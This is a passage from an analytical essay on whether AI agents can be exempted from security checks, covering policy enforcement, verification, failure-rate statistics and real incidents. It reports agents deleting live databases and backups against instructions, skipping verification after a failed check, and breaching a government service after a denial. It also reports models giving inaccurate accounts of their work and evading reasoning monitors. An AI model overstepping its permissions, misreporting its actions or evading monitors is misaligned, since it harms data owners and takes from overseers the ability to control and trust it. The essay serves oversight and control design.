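Christodorescu and colleagues call this mismatch a semantic gap. Older systems had layers with stable meanings, such as the boundary between a program and the operating system's kernel, where SELinux applies its rules. An agent that moves a mouse has no such layer between its decision and its action.

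ceLLMate uses one that already exists in the browser. An agent could post a comment on a GitLab issue by clicking a button or by pressing a series of keys, and it could reach the page by several routes. Whichever it chooses, the browser has to send the website a request to add the comment. ceLLMate checks that request, so its policy doesn't have to anticipate the clicks. A redesigned page with the button in a different place wouldn't change the rule either, as long as the request stayed the same.

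The site's developers still have to explain what each request does, and even that may not be enough. On GitLab, for example, a rule that permits comments on issue 745 would also let the agent close the issue by commenting "/close", unless the check read the comment's text.

### Guaranteed safe AI

FORGE and OBPE treat the agent as a black box and limit what it can do. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious use of proof, called guaranteed safe AI. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check the proof.

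For the agent with the release plan, the specification might be that no outsider learns the release date. This is much closer to what the developer wants than a rule about email, but the world model would have to cover what contributors already know and what they could work out from the agent's messages. The reconstructed email addresses suggest that this would be difficult even for a single database field.

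Critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough, especially where people are involved, and a proof based on a wrong model may guarantee nothing. Defenders can reply that a model of one limited setting may be accurate enough, and that people can at least examine explicit assumptions. That reply is more convincing for a machine with a fixed job than for an agent that takes on any task its user gives it.

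Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that provable defences can rely on a language model. One reason is that these models represent text as continuous numbers, so attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

Later work on agents has produced narrower results. FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action won't run, OBPE guarantees that an agent's rules can't exceed the owner's, and Nikolaou and colleagues can check a CaMeL program before it starts. None of these methods models the world outside the software or requires a proof about how the language model behaves.

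They also leave people to get the policy right. Palumbo and colleagues let users write a policy in English and have a language model translate it into Datalog. They check that every requirement in the English text has at least one rule and that every rule corresponds to a requirement, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct. Neither check would detect a requirement that the user forgot to write down.

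## Whether an agent can earn an exemption

The proofs for FORGE, OBPE and the checks on CaMeL programs cover the software around a model. Exempting an agent from that software requires evidence about the model itself. A language model meets neither of Anderson's conditions for an exempt program, because a prompt injection can tamper with it and nobody can analyse it completely. The evidence for an exemption therefore has to come mostly from tests.

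### Examining a program and testing a model

The exempt programs of the KSOS period, such as the print spooler, at least gave examiners something definite to study:

| | Exempt program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The code, until somebody installs a new version | The numbers learned in training, until the supplier replaces the model, though one prompt can produce different outputs |
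| Duty | One job, known beforehand | Whatever the user asks |
| What examiners can read | Every instruction | What the agent wrote and did in the cases they tried |
| Best result they can hope for | A proof about the code | A failure rate on the cases they tried |

Rushby complained that examiners seldom got as far as a proof in practice, so a defender of agents can fairly object to a standard that the old exempt programs didn't meet either. Even from an informal review, though, a reviewer can learn roughly what a short program with one job can do. But watching an agent summarise a thousand issues reveals little about how it would restore a Mac from a backup disk.

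### A guarantee that holds most of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and that the probability depends on the model's inputs and the rest of its context. They contrast this with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that marks a region of memory as data. The processor never runs anything in that region as a program, so other defences can build on the setting. If the bit worked only most of the time, an attacker would keep trying until it failed.

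One recommendation is to correct a model's mistakes using outside information that doesn't depend on the model. SkillFence, for example, checks a voice assistant's interpretation of a command against the user's browsing history and installed apps.

Even a low failure rate adds up over many actions. If each action fails with probability p, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is

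1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Twenty developers whose agents each take 100 actions a day would reach 10,000 actions in a five-day week.

The same formula gives how much testing is needed to establish a failure rate. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

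| Failure chance per action | At least one failure in 10,000 actions | Failure-free trials needed to support that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | About 3 million |

In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received some flags, and even a run with none would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 1 in 18,000.

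### What independence leaves out

Real failures cluster. Suppose 100 people use an agent, and it fails only on a kind of work that just one of them does, where it gets 1 action in 100 wrong. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 99 of the users will never see a failure, and the other can expect about 100 in 10,000 actions. The 63% figure is wrong for all of them, and the one user affected could not have predicted the failures from the average.

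Attackers make an exemption harder to justify because they choose the inputs. A low attack success rate in bypass mode covers only the attacks that were tested, and someone who finds a text that works can send it to every copy of the model.

One action also affects the next, because an agent that gets an error or a refusal may try something riskier. In Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. The formula also counts every failure equally, whether the agent damages a scratch file or a customer database.

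### People and ordinary software fail too

One reply is that nothing in a computer system is perfectly reliable, and people are often less reliable than the agents they supervise. The paid testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through. Hardy's compiler used no artificial intelligence, yet it destroyed a billing file.

It can even be hard to establish who failed. In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the TV contest *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the programme director also cited a failed backup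 and did not entirely rule out a role for AI.

This reply is enough to reject the demand that an agent be perfect before anyone uses it. It is a much weaker argument for an exemption, because organisations don't exempt people from checks either. An employee's account gives access to only some systems, and large payments often need a second signature. An agent that proved as reliable as a good employee would have earned an employee's permissions, and somebody would still have to write those down and enforce them.

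Employees also make mistakes one at a time and at human speed, whereas thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. In ordinary software, a developer can usually reproduce a bug by repeating the conditions that caused it, then correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. But retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

### Four incidents

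In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

In 2026, the law professor William Baude published his exchange with an agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message admitting that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident".

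OpenAI says that in June 2026 one of its experimental models got into a non-public part of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The model's task, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* concludes that the model treated a denial as a reason to look for another way in. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the access was unauthorised and apologises for it.

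RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, describes another deletion, at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. In each case, a rule outside the model could have covered the action:

| Incident | Permission the agent had | What it did | Harm | Rule that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Write access to the live database | Deleted data after an instruction to change nothing | Lemkin lost the data until he restored it | Coding agents may change only a development copy |
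| PocketOS | Enough access to delete the live database and its backups | Deleted both within seconds, despite safety instructions | The company lost its working data and the backups | No agent may delete backups; a person approves deletion of live data |
| Medicare statistics | Internet access for research | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files | Unauthorised access to a government system; OpenAI found no access to patient records | The agent may read published pages and must stop at a refusal |
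| Baude's notes | Write access to his teaching files | Deleted the syllabus and class notes | Temporary loss, until he restored them from Dropbox | The agent may edit the old notes but may not delete files |

Lemkin's instruction and the safety instructions at PocketOS were given to the model, and nothing else enforced them. Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of Git in Sky, told RIAMO that a ban that exists only in a conversation with a model places no technical limit on the model. Separating the databases or denying the agent permission to delete backups would have worked regardless of what the agent concluded about its task.

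The Medicare rule is harder to enforce. A list of approved websites would not have helped, because the research might well have needed that site. A proxy would have needed detailed knowledge of the site to tell an ordinary request for a published table from an attempt to get further in. OpenAI eventually chose a blunter remedy, resuming training of its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the Medicare case was one of several in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic breached outside systems during laboratory tests.

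Incidents like these can't establish a failure rate, because people rarely report the tasks an agent completes correctly. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a broader survey, counts 188 cases of damage with no attacker. According to RIAMO, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. They recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running a dangerous command.

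Cyera, which sells security products for AI, estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate assumes that the person would have refused. Anthropic's testers mostly didn't refuse, though they were approving a stream of commands, most of them harmless. People might pay more attention to a prompt that appeared only before an irreversible action.

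### GPT-6 Astra and the version after it

In September 2026, OpenAI published results that looked like excellent evidence for trusting an agent. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

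Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

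Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the new version had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. It was also more inclined to carry on without asking, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. To an agent that has learned to finish its tasks, a refused permission looks like an obstacle just as a missing file does, but only the missing file is a reason to try something else.

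OpenAI's decision is evidence that testing can work, because the company found the problem before release. But an exemption based on tests has to end when the model changes. A customer who had exempted GPT-6 Astra because of its 0% test result and kept the exemption for the next version would have been relying on a result that no longer applied.

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about what it couldn't do, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it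 was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Whether capability helps the case

More capable models often make fewer mistakes. Help Net Security reports that on OpenAI's set of prompts designed to cause errors, Terra's error rate at its lowest reported effort fell from 53.6% to 16.7% between versions. A model that understands requests better should also be less likely to cancel somebody else's job when a user says "cancel my job". For honest mistakes, greater capability is therefore a reason to give an agent more freedom.

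People tend to offset that improvement by relying on the agent more, though. If a new model fails a tenth as often but its users have it take ten times as many actions, they should expect the same number of failures. If they also trust it with production systems, each failure will do more damage. A more capable agent also has more ways to get past a restriction, as Medicare's statistics service found.

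Tests also become harder to interpret, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it than at work. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi thinks evaluations grow more misleading over time, so he reads an unchanged score for GPT-6.2 Astra as a sign of decline. That goes beyond the evidence, but an unchanged score does support an exemption less strongly if the model is more aware of being tested.

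OpenAI added checks when its models became more capable. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before expanding its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI had special reason for caution because this was its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. A small business doesn't face the same risks, but it also knows much less about the model.

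Checks may also hinder a better model less, as the FIDES results suggested. An agent that can find a permitted route after a refusal loses less work, so a capable agent has less need of an exemption, although the TODO-list problem remains.

### Wider permissions for reversible actions

The choice doesn't have to be the same for every action. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions a check would stop, L the average damage from one of them, and c the cost of checking an action, including delays and false alarms. Skipping the check makes sense when

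p × d × L < c

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, the check stops 83% of those, and each check costs one cent. Skipping the check then saves money only if a harmful action does less than about $120 of damage on average. A bad edit that git can undo will usually fall below that threshold, but the loss of a live database won't. The estimated rate of harmful actions is the weakest part of the calculation, particularly where an attacker can raise the rate. An error in that estimate matters much less where the damage is small.

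Claude Code's auto mode already works roughly this way. It lets the agent edit project files without review, but returns to prompting the user after repeated blocks. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, it ends the process.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the backups. Baude got his notes back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions, while the Swedish producers had to edit a season again from raw footage. Somebody should therefore test restoring from the backups before letting an agent delete files freely. The agent also must not be able to change or delete the backups, or it can make a reversible deletion permanent, as the one at PocketOS did. Some actions change no data but still can't be undone with a backup, such as reading a password and sending it to a stranger.

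Permission for an irreversible action can cover just one use. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update by product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

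In the design Vuppala proposes, an employee called Emily confirms one request for one dashboard. The agent's permission to submit that request works once and expires if unused. A separate service, whose credential the agent never sees, makes the change after an approver agrees. For riskier requests, Emily has to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey. An urgent message might still persuade the agent to try a shortcut, but the application would reject the call.

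An agent could slowly earn more than this by building up a good record. If it takes 200 actions of some kind each day, it needs 150 days without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The model may be replaced before then, as OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. A company could get there sooner by pooling records from many users, but the pooled average might hide the one kind of work on which the agent fails.

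Withdrawing permission after a failure also requires somebody to notice it. OpenAI's model entered the Medicare service on 18 June. The company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Until August, the model's record on that task would have looked clean. The agent's own account can't be relied on to reveal a failure, given that GPT-6.2 Astra more often leaves obstacles out of its reports. The record has to come from logs that the agent cannot edit, and someone has to read them. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.
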